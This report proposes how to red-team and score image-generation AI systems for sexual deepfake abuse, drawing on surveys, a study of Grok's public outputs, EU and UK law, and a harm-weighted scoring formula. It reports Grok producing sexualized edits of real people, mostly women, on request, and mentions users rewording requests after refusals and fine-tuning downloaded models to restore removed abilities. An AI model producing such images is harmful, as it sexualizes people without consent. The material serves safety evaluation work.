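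All of these images date from after X announced fixes. In January 2026 the company limited image generation through the Grok account to paying subscribers and introduced restrictions meant to stop users from editing real people into revealing clothes. The study shows that these measures didn't end the abuse, but it can't show how much they helped because it has no data from before January. It also can't show how often Grok refused requests, because the team analysed only conversations in which Grok made an image.

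The 1,526 cases came from 839 users. Of those users, 669 appeared only once and accounted for 44% of the cases, while nine accounted for 20%, an average of about 34 cases each. Some users who appeared once had probably made other requests that the sample missed. Still, a test should cover both a user who tries once and a user who keeps coming back.

Most cases (85.9%) targeted one person, and 80.9% of the targets looked feminine, much as in Thorn's small sample of makers. Content creators made up 25.1% of targets, celebrities 23.9% and private individuals 22.7%. The figure for private individuals is rough, because the AI model identified people's public roles correctly only 52% of the time when checked, and the human annotators often disagreed too. Fontana and colleagues think the figure is probably too low, since some private people were put in other categories, but some people may also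 have been wrongly counted as private. Private people are probably a larger share of targets elsewhere, because someone making a fake of a classmate or an ex has good reason not to ask for it in public.

### Sexualized images without nudity

Of the confirmed cases, 60.4% included a request for more revealing clothes, 54.1% for a sexualized outfit, and only 42.2% for removing clothing or otherwise showing more of the body. A fifth included a request for a different pose or camera angle. Many conversations contained several kinds of request. It isn't known how many of the finished images showed nudity, but many probably didn't.

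These images are hard for automated filters to detect. A nudity filter checks a finished picture for exposed body parts, and a picture of a woman in a costume may show none. The same picture could be an advertisement or a snapshot from a fancy-dress party. It is abusive because someone made it by sexualizing an ordinary photo of her without her agreement, which a filter can't detect from the result alone. BodyBench's main measure has a similar weakness because it checks for exposed body parts and bare skin.

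A test without such images would miss much of what users asked Grok for, though there are reasons to leave them out. People edit clothes for many innocent purposes, such as trying on a dress or designing a costume, and the three annotators in the Grok study disagreed about whether some pictures were intimate.

A better solution is to report them as a separate category and pair each sexualizing request with a similar harmless one, so that a system can't do well by refusing every change of clothes. The grader should see the original photo and the whole conversation as well as the result, because three-quarters of the Grok cases combined at least two kinds of change. OpenAI's newer image system already checks the uploaded picture and the request together, but the company hasn't published how well that check works on its own.

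### Scenarios drawn from the evidence

OpenAI's testers write deliberately difficult prompts, but the perpetrators described in the surveys and interviews mostly seem less determined. Many know the person they target, start from an ordinary photo, have little technical skill, and act out of curiosity or on impulse.

Safeguards that recognise famous faces or names do not protect a classmate or a neighbour, so a test needs photos of many people whom no system could recognise. Someone acting on a whim will probably ask plainly and may give up after a refusal, so plain requests repeated with many different photos would measure the risk from such people better than a few ingenious ones. A system that withstands experts seeking nude images can plausibly withstand a teenager seeking them too, but those experts may never try the milder requests that were so common on X.

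Skilled users also have other tools. Medeiros and colleagues found 1,049 mentions on 4chan of the nudifying model most often discussed there, but only 18 mentions of it in the six Reddit communities they studied. In those communities, they found links to 54 commercial nudify apps. A refusal by a mainstream chatbot therefore probably makes the most difference to people who wouldn't install anything themselves.

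The table below starts from the four types of perpetrator that the surveys and interviews describe. It adds friends who want a joke, people who keep the image to themselves and people who make their requests in public.

| Perpetrator | Target | Starting material | Purpose | Supporting evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner or ex-partner | The other partner | Holiday photos or selfies, perhaps real intimate pictures | Punish, control or humiliate | Strong. Perpetrators in the 2026 survey by Umbach and colleagues named partners most often, and interviews describe the motive |
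| Pupil | Classmate, usually a girl | School portrait or social media photo | Curiosity, amusement, status or bullying | Strong on incidents: Medeiros and colleagues cite reports from nearly 90 schools. Weak on motives |
| Friend or colleague | Someone in the same group, often a man | Group photo or profile picture | A joke | Moderate. People who shared fakes most often said it was for fun, but few interviews describe such cases |
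| Person who keeps the image private | Acquaintance or celebrity | Any clear photo | Trying out the tool, sexual gratification | Moderate on curiosity, which makers often mentioned. Weak on how many never share |
| Blackmailer | Stranger met online | Profile picture or a still from a video call | Money | Moderate, but only from victims, including four of the 15 in the Australian interviews |
| Forum member who asks others to make the image | Celebrity or acquaintance | Photos collected online | Gratification, standing in the group | Strong on the requests, weak on who makes them |
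| Social media user who asks a chatbot in public | Creator, celebrity, politician or private person | Photo already on the platform | Mostly unknown | Strong on the requests: 1,526 cases in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* |

Ordinary photos are the most important input for a test, whichever perpetrator it simulates. *Traces of Abuse* points out that a man taking revenge on a former partner used to need a real recording of her, and a blackmailer usually had to persuade the victim to send pictures. Now either can start from a photo on social media.

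Few people tell a chatbot that they want revenge, so the request will seldom reveal the user's purpose. The purpose still affects what testers look for in the result. A blackmailer needs a face that the victim's friends will recognise and a picture that they will believe, while friends making a fake as a joke may find a crude one funnier. Purposes can also be mixed. According to Debby Herbenick, a professor of adolescent sexual behaviour whom Fowler cites, research on teenage sexting has long found flirtation and curiosity as well as bullying and harassment. Scenarios with a seemingly friendly user are therefore as realistic as those with an openly hostile one.

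Testers should run each scenario with targets of both sexes and a range of skin colours, body types and photo qualities. An average failure rate could hide safeguards that work well on studio portraits but badly on dim party snapshots. The surveys give no reason to test only women, though women should probably be the majority of the targets.

### What the EU ban changes

These tests have had legal importance in the European Union since 2 December 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, to ban AI systems that produce realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, or that produce child sexual abuse material. Companies that break the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

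The ban covers more than dedicated nudify apps. As quoted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), it also makes a general-purpose system illegal if such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks adequate safeguards against foreseeable misuse. Surveys and incident reports are good evidence of what is foreseeable. Nearly 90 schools have reported fakes of classmates, so a developer would struggle to argue that it couldn't have expected a pupil to try making one.

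The ban is narrower than the scenarios. It covers intimate parts and sexually explicit activities, and it exempts edits that don't increase the exposure of intimate parts or alter a sexually explicit act. It often wouldn't cover an edit that puts someone in a sexualized costume. A developer that tests only for what the law forbids could comply and still let through many images like those on X. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027.

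Testing also does nothing about tools whose makers want them to produce nudes. The day after the EU's ban on AI nudification began to apply, NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. The Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta what they are doing to keep such apps off their services. Fowler reports that San Francisco's city attorney wrote to Apple and Google in July 2026 demanding that they remove 13 face-swapping apps.

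### Limits on testing

The first difficulty is consent, because a test that made sexual images of real people without asking them would itself be an instance of the abuse. Qiwei and colleagues used only invented adults, arguing that the images could hurt real people even if they had agreed. That is a sensible default, but tests with invented faces can't show whether a system treats famous people differently from unknown ones, and a system may respond somewhat differently to an AI-made photo than to a real snapshot.

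Photos of adult volunteers could still be useful for testing the checks a system runs before it makes an image. Testers can switch off image generation, submit a request with the photo, and record whether the system blocks it. This wouldn't test the check on the finished picture, for which invented adults remain the better choice.

**Sexual images of children** are harder to simulate, because making them is a crime in many countries even for a safety test. The school cases mostly involve minors, and the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children received over 30,000 reports in 2025 about users trying to generate child abuse material, according to Medeiros and colleagues. Most developers therefore can't lawfully run one of the best-documented scenarios in the table from start to finish.

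Britain has begun to create a legal way to test whether AI can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Hanson (2025), in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, wrote as a Home Office minister that the law blocked companies from doing this testing or exposed them to serious legal risk. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, gives the government a power to permit it. Under Hanson's proposal, ministers would use regulations to create a defence for people they had authorised, which would also cover images of adults. The power does not protect testers until ministers use it.

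The same Act makes it a crime to possess an AI model adapted to make child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. The government's factsheet on the Act says the testing power could allow approved organisations to hold such models to find out what they can do. In other countries, a developer would need to check national law before doing anything similar.

Without authorisation, developers can separately test how often a system blocks sexual edits of invented adults and how often it recognises that the person in a harmless photo may be under 18. Suppose the first check misses 2% of cases and the second misses 10%. If the errors are independent, 0.2% of attempts to sexualize a minor will get past both. If the photos that defeat one check also tend to defeat the other, the figure could be as high as 2%. Separate tests can't show how much the errors overlap, so developers should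 assume the higher figure.

After releasing a **downloadable model**, a developer can't see how people use it, refuse requests, or fix or withdraw the copies people have downloaded. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of 4chan, reports that people can adapt such models to depict a specific person with as few as 20 photographs. Medeiros and colleagues counted 156 small add-on files on 4chan that adapted models to depict specific famous women. The British factsheet describes a web page with links to adapted models that reproduced the likenesses of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse.

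Results from a hosted service provide very little evidence about downloaded copies of a model. The Sora 2 figures, for example, come from a version of the model trained to be helpful without refusing, so they measure the filters that OpenAI runs around it. A downloaded model comes without those filters. A developer that plans to release its model's files should therefore test the model alone, and also test whether modest further training restores abilities the developer tried to remove. It should do this before release because it cannot recall the files afterward.

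The EU ban covers outcomes that a system can produce "without requiring significant technical modification". It isn't obvious whether adding a small file made by someone else is significant, which leaves some doubt about who is responsible afterwards. In the meantime, websites that host the files can act. Medeiros and colleagues point to the policy on real people's likenesses at Civitai, a large public library of such models, as an example.

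### Abuse that the surveys have not caught up with

A threat model based on surveys may miss newer forms of abuse. A developer working only from the questions in the 2023 ten-country survey, for example, would not have thought to simulate a user who asks for the image publicly, under the victim's own post. *Traces of Abuse* describes another possibility that the surveys don't measure separately, in which someone secretly photographs a clothed stranger and then uses AI to remove the clothes from the photo.

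The objection is right that tools change quickly, but perpetrators' motives and their relationships to victims change more slowly. Partners, classmates and blackmailers were abusing people with real images long before these tools existed. *Traces of Abuse* finds that AI mainly changed how perpetrators obtain the picture and how easily investigators can trace them. The Grok cases fit this pattern too, since the method was new but most of the targets were women and many were private individuals. The table's entries on perpetrators and targets should therefore stay accurate longer than those on starting material.

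Cheap tools can also attract people who would not otherwise have committed image-based sexual abuse. For example, some people may make a deepfake out of curiosity about the software, a motive with no close equivalent among people who leak real photos. New tools may introduce other motives that no survey has asked about yet.

Developers can find some of these changes sooner in their own records of what people request. Those records seldom show how the user knows the person in the photo or what he does with the result, which surveys and interviews are good at finding out. A developer could use the scenarios for its routine tests and leave the rest of its testing to outside testers who can try anything, as OpenAI did with Sora 2. If the testers or the records reveal a pattern missing from the table, the developer should add it as a scenario without waiting for a survey to confirm it.

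## How test failures could be scored by the harm they would do

Developers mostly score safety tests by counting. The refusal rate, for example, is the share of harmful test requests that a model declines. It is easy to calculate and compare, but it counts every failure equally. A crude fake of a film star, one of thousands already online, lowers the rate as much as a convincing fake of a nurse that her ex-husband sends to her colleagues.

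Most AI safety tests do not score failures by how much harm they would do. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that 166 relied mainly or only on the share of tests passed or failed. Only 36 distinguished between levels of harm, and only 14 of those justified the levels by citing research, industry standards or usage policies.

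### Why equal rates can hide unequal harm

An image system can respond safely to a harmful request without refusing it. A user may ask it to undress someone and get back a picture of that person fully dressed, which OpenAI records as a safe image. The failure rate, the share of harmful requests for which the user receives a forbidden picture, is therefore a better starting point than the refusal rate.

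The failure rate still depends on which requests the testers chose. OpenAI says its test results don't represent how often such requests arise in real use. To correct for this, Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the share of requests that a model doesn't refuse by the share of real conversations that contain such requests. They tried this on Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic language model, which refused 97.8% of requests about self-harm and 95.1% of hateful ones. Hateful requests were nearly three times as common as self-harm requests in a collection of real conversations, so by this estimate the model would let through about six times as many of them in real use.

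The harm a model's failures do also depends on how many people use it. Yu and colleagues also tested chatbots on conversations with American teenagers about mental health. In scenarios about suicide attempts, one OpenAI model and one Anthropic model each gave inadequate answers 12.5% of the time. But the estimated harm from the OpenAI model was about 14 times as great, mainly because far more teenagers use it. These estimates rest on assumptions about how often teenagers use each service, not on counts of people actually harmed.

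Some researchers have begun to grade the severity of each failure. *MME-Safety* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, reports the average severity of a model's harmful answers alongside the share of answers that are harmful. Both numbers are needed, since the average alone would rank a model that fails once at severity 5 as worse than one that fails 50 times at severity 4. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) sorts the failures of language models into four levels, from negligible to high, according to how severe the harm could be and how likely it is. A sexual deepfake alone reveals little about how likely harm is, because the picture doesn't show who made it or what that person will do with it. Surveys and interviews can supply some of that information.

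### A formula for expected harm

Engineers often estimate risk by multiplying how likely a failure is by how bad the result would be. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, builds on Srivastava and Sah's version, which uses the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the severity of that harm.

Sexual deepfakes need a slightly different formula, because making the image may already harm the person in it, before anyone else sees it. The version below is an original proposal and not an established metric:

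Expected harm = the sum, over all scenarios, of N × f × (M + q × D)

- N is the number of attempts in that scenario.
- f is the chance that the model complies.
- M is the harm of making the image.
- q is the chance that someone shares the image, uses it as a threat or discovers it.
- D is the harm that this adds.

Each scenario is one threat model, such as a pupil using a classmate's school portrait. The total estimates how much harm a service might do. Dividing it by the number of attempts gives a fairer comparison of two models, because the more popular one would otherwise nearly always look worse.

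Whether M should be above zero depends on whether an image harms anyone if nobody ever shares or discovers it, which is disputed. A developer who thinks it harms nobody can set M to zero, but the image still counts through q × D, since it may not stay secret.

People can also try again after a refusal. If a model complies with 5% of requests and attempts are independent, someone who tries five times has a 23% chance of getting the image (1 − 0.95^5). If N counts people, f should be the chance that a person succeeds before giving up.

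The formula should cover harmful pictures that the developer's own rules allow. *R-BED* points out that harm can come from misuse even when nothing has technically gone wrong. If a company lets users put a stranger in a bikini, a test that checks only for broken rules will record no failure.

Surveys can inform some of these terms much better than others.

| Term | What surveys offer | What is missing |
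|---|---|---|
| Attempts (N) | The share of people who admit making, sharing or threatening to share a sexual deepfake | Images per person, the tool used and attempts that failed |
| Chance of compliance (f) | Nothing | Developers have to test this themselves |
| Harm of making (M) | A few comments from victims whose images stayed private | Any effect on people who never find out |
| Chance of sharing, threats or discovery (q) | Answers from the 24 makers in Thorn's survey, most of whom had shared images | A reliable figure for sharing, and any figure for discovery |
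| Added harm (D) | Effects that victims of image-based sexual abuse report | Separate figures for deepfakes and for each kind of perpetrator |

Only makers can say what share of images stayed secret. Victims' comments on M are rare and come from people who know that the image exists. One Dutch woman told Umbach and colleagues that she didn't see a problem because the man who had filmed her "has kept all the footage to himself until now". Her footage was real, and other people would feel differently about a fake.

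A developer's own records are a better source for N than any survey. The study of Grok's public replies comes close to an outside estimate of N, but it covered only fulfilled requests, so it measured N × f.

### An invented example

Suppose testers send each of two models 1,000 harmful requests, 500 about celebrities and 500 about private people. Each model fails 50 times, so both have a failure rate of 5%. These numbers are invented.

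Suppose also that making an image does 0.5 units of harm, whoever it shows, and that half of all images are later shared, used as a threat or discovered. When that happens, it adds 1 unit of harm for a celebrity and 5 for a private person, who may have to convince her family and employer that the picture is fake. The expected harm is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 1 unit for an image of a celebrity and 0.5 + 0.5 × 5 = 3 units for an image of a private person.

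| | Celebrity failures | Private-person failures | Failure rate | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 45 | 5 | 5% | 45 × 1 + 5 × 3 = 60 |
| Model B | 5 | 45 | 5% | 5 × 1 + 45 × 3 = 140 |

Model B would do more than twice as much harm as the other model. The dispute over secret images doesn't change the ranking here, because Model B still scores higher, 115 to 35, when the harm of making an image is set to zero.

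The ranking depends on what share of real requests are about celebrities. The scores above assume half, as in the test. If the share were 90%, 1,000 requests would produce a score of 84 for Model A and 36 for Model B. The two models would score the same if the share were three-quarters. To tell which model is safer, a developer would need to know roughly what share of its own users' requests are about celebrities.

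Counting views instead of victims could also reverse the models' ranking. If a celebrity fake gets 10,000 views and a fake of a private person gets 50, Model A's failures would lead to 450,250 views and Model B's to 52,250, so Model A would look almost nine times worse.

Views are a poor measure of harm because the 50 viewers may include everyone whose opinion matters to the victim, while most of the 10,000 viewers have never met the celebrity. But an image that spreads widely is harder to remove and reaches more people who might threaten the victim, so it would be reasonable to raise D for images that are likely to spread. Multiplying the whole score by the number of views would give views far too much influence. Counting victims is also flawed because the 257th video of the same actress would add nothing to the score.

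### Who should set the weights

The weight of 3 in the example was arbitrary, and a real metric would need a better source for its weights. They could come from the public, victims or clinical measurements such as depression scores, but these sources produce quite different weights.

#### Observers

Eaton, Scott and colleagues ran the most relevant experiment on what observers think, reported in *Perceptions of sexualized deepfake abuse across three nations*. In November 2024 they showed 1,925 adults in the United States, Britain and Australia one of six AI-generated nude images, each of an invented Black, East Asian or white woman or man. Participants were asked to imagine that someone had taken a photo of a clothed person from social media, undressed them with an app and shared the result. They then rated the harm from 1 to 5 by answering whether the image could seriously hurt the person,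 make them feel sexually violated or benefit them.

Participants judged women slightly more harmed than men, both by the making of the image (4.17 against 4.04) and by the sharing of it (4.22 against 4.07). American participants judged that making the image harmed the Black woman less (3.78) than the East Asian woman (4.05) or the white woman (4.11). Eaton and colleagues found no such difference for sharing, or among British and Australian participants. *There is nothing fake about the harm*, by Eaton and three of the same colleagues, repeats the finding about the Black woman without these limits.

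Who gave the rating mattered more than the sex of the victim. Men rated the harm of making the image at 3.98 and women at 4.23, a gap about twice as wide as the one between ratings for male and female victims. Americans gave lower ratings than British or Australian participants. A developer who asked the public for weights would therefore get different numbers depending on whom they asked. About four-fifths of this sample was white.

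These ratings can't separate the harm of making an image from the harm of sharing it, either. The two averages are almost identical, but participants already knew the image had been shared when they rated its making.

Observers' judgements also depend on how the victim behaves. In *Initial tweet valence, abuse volume, and observer Dark Tetrad characteristics influence perceptions*, a study of abuse aimed at female celebrities on Twitter, participants considered the abuse less severe when the celebrity's own post had been negative. More manipulative participants also tended to consider it less severe. Weights based on observers' judgements could give less protection to outspoken women, who are among the people perpetrators target.

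#### Victims and clinical measures

Victims' ratings of harm can differ from what outsiders assume. In *Beyond Harassment* (2026), which covers another kind of online abuse, disabled users of social virtual reality rated the severity of harms they had experienced. Having to conceal their disability got the highest average rating, while humiliation from mockery, which an outsider might have put near the top, got a relatively low one. Ratings of some other harms varied so widely that an average would have described few users' ratings well.

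Which group of victims reports more harm also depends on the kind of harm researchers ask about. Umbach and colleagues cite an earlier study in several countries in which white women were more likely than women from ethnic minorities to report negative feelings or worries about reputation and safety, while women from minorities more often reported damage to their relationships. The kind of harm used to weight test failures would therefore affect which group's experiences count for more.

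Clinical measures don't require people to judge their own harm, but they are scarce and their results conflict. Of the two studies that Umbach and colleagues cite, one found no difference between male victims and other men, and the other found that the gap in general psychological symptoms between victims and non-victims was wider among men than among women. The table shows how this affects a single weight.

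| Source of the weight | A man's weight if a woman's is 1 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Observers in the experiment by Eaton and colleagues | About 0.97 | Reflects the raters' assumptions about men and women |
| Victims in the survey by Umbach and colleagues who reported harm to their mental health | About 0.59 | Covers real images as well as fakes, and men may report more pranks |
| Clinical comparisons | Zero in one study, possibly above 1 in another | Few victims, and each study compares victims only with others of the same sex |

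A sensible compromise is to base the weights mainly on victims' reports, check them against clinical measures as better ones appear, and leave out observers' ratings. Observers could still help decide which images count as sexual, because that depends more on social meaning than on suffering.

Scores also arguably should not depend on the victim's sex or race. A metric built on the American ratings would count a fake of a Black woman as a smaller failure, so a developer following it would have less reason to fix the problem. It seems better to weight failures by scenario, such as blackmail, a joke among friends or a leak to a school, and to count everyone in the same scenario equally. If men's incidents are milder because more of them are pranks, the scenario weights will reflect that. This approach can understate harm to people for whom the same image has worse consequences, such as a woman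 whose family would punish her, but that could be a separate scenario.

### Existing scales

Developers would save work if they could adopt a tested severity scale for online sexual abuse, but most existing scales don't measure severity. *Measuring Technology-Facilitated Sexual Violence and Abuse* (Pak, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 319 studies and found 218 different measures. Of these, 91% recorded what people had done or experienced, and few covered the impact. Tactics that use AI were largely missing, and only 55 of the studies gave details of how well their measure worked.

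Anastasia Powell and Nicola Henry's widely used questionnaire on victimization has 21 items, ranging from offensive messages to threats to post a nude image. The version in *Technology-facilitated sexual violence among Italian youths* scores each item 0 for "never", 1 for "once" and 2 for "more than once". Someone who has received two offensive messages scores 2, while someone who has received one threat to post a nude image scores 1. The total reflects how often abuse happened and is a poor guide to how much it hurt.

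In *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online*, Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues (2021) measured severity through observers' judgments. They asked 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries to rate how upsetting 66 kinds of harmful content were on a five-point scale. For each kind, participants also named a fine for the person who posted it and an amount that Facebook should spend on removing it.

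On the five-point scale, Americans rated images of child sexual exploitation, the most severe item, only 1.88 times as high as clickbait, the least severe. When they could set a fine of any size, the ratio was almost 15. Jiang and colleagues conclude that short scales understate the difference between bad and terrible content. But the higher ratio depends partly on how they processed the answers. They capped the highest 5% of fines because some were absurd, and set each participant's lowest answer to zero, which raises the ratios.

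Rankings of intimate images posted without consent also varied by country. Participants in Egypt ranked them as relatively severe, while those in Brazil and the United States ranked them lower. A developer with users worldwide would have to choose between setting different weights for different countries and using a single set that people in some countries would reject.

### Objections to weighted scores

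Surveys rarely ask which tool made the image, so they can't connect a victim's experience to a particular model. The 2026 survey of three countries grouped all AI tools together, and the ten-country survey didn't ask about the tool at all. Without that link, a score can't show how many people a system has been used to victimize, though it can help a developer compare two versions of the system or decide which failures to fix first.

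A user refused by a chatbot can often turn to a nudify app, so developers may argue that the harm would have happened anyway. The formula can account for this by multiplying each scenario's harm by the share of users who would have given up after a refusal. If 80% would have gone elsewhere, only a fifth of the harm would count toward the score.

Nobody seems to have measured that share, but it probably isn't tiny, since far more adults admit to this abuse with AI than with older editing tools. Developers could also misuse the discount. If ten services all comply, each developer can point to the other nine services and claim a score near zero, while the abuse continues. Developers should publish the full score and, if they want to apply a discount, show it separately with the evidence for it.

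**An average can hide harm to a small group.** Suppose one model fails on 2% of requests, whoever is in the photo. Another fails on 1% of requests for most people, but on 21% for the 5% of people whose skin tone or photo quality makes its filters less reliable. Its overall rate is also 2% (0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 21%), so equal weights would give the two models the same score.

Developers should therefore publish the failure rate for each group and highlight the worst one. Each group needs enough tests, because a model that passes all 25 tests for a group could still have a true failure rate as high as 11%. It takes about 300 passes with no failures to bring that upper limit down to 1%. Some failures should also have a cap that better results elsewhere can't offset. For example, a developer shouldn't be able to make up for sexual images of children by blocking more fakes of celebrities.

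**Weighted scores look more exact than they are.** *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice from AI, weights mild, moderate and severe harms in the ratio 1 to 8 to 24. The researchers tried many sets of weights and chose this one because it gave stable rankings. Stable rankings are a reasonable basis for comparing models, but they don't show that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. In Yu and colleagues' mental health test, experts converted three levels of need into weights of 0.1, 0.4 and 1, so the highest level counts only ten times as much as the lowest.

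The best protection is to report scores for a range of weights. In the invented example, replacing the weight of 3 for private people with 1.88 gives scores of about 54 and 90, and replacing it with 15 gives 120 and 680. Model B is worse at any weight above 1, as long as half of all requests are about celebrities. That ranking is worth reporting, but the claim that Model B is "2.3 times as harmful" is not. If a ranking changes within the plausible range of weights, the developer should say so and publish the failures for each scenario without a total.

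### Survey questions that would help

A few extra questions could fill most of the gaps in the formula.

| Whom to ask | Question | What it would inform |
|---|---|---|
| People who have made, or tried to make, a sexual image of someone with AI | In the past 12 months, how many people did you do this to, and how did you know them? | Attempts in each scenario |
| The same people | What did you use the last time: a general chatbot, an app made for undressing photos, software on your own computer, or another person's help? | Attempts with each kind of tool |
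| The same people | Has a tool ever refused? If so, did you give up, reword the request or use another tool? | The chance of success per person, and the share of harm that another tool would have done |
| The same people | What happened to the last image you made, and does the person in it know about it? | The chance of sharing, threats or discovery |
| Victims | What effects, if any, did the most recent incident have on you, and how long did they last? | The added harm in a typical case |
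| Victims | Did anyone who saw the image believe that it was real? | How much a believable picture adds to the harm |

The question about effects should offer "none" as an answer, which the ten-country survey did not. The questions in the table are new proposals, so researchers would need to try them on a small group first to see whether people understand them.

The ten-country survey asked about the most significant incident. The question proposed here asks about the most recent one instead, because the formula needs the average harm. Researchers could ask about both if there is room.

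The question about tools should describe types of tools without naming nudify apps, because a list of names would advertise them to thousands of respondents. The question about refusals is likely to get more honest answers than the others, since admitting a failed attempt is less shameful than admitting a successful one. Many people will still be reluctant to answer, and the survey must not store anything that could identify them.

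The main practical limit is the small number of makers a survey would find. In a survey of about 7,200 adults, roughly 290 people might admit to the abuse. That is enough to estimate figures such as the share whose victims know about the image to within about six percentage points. If those people were split evenly among five scenarios, each group would have only 58 people and a margin of about 13 points. Repeating the survey for three years and combining the answers would reduce the margin for each scenario to about seven points.
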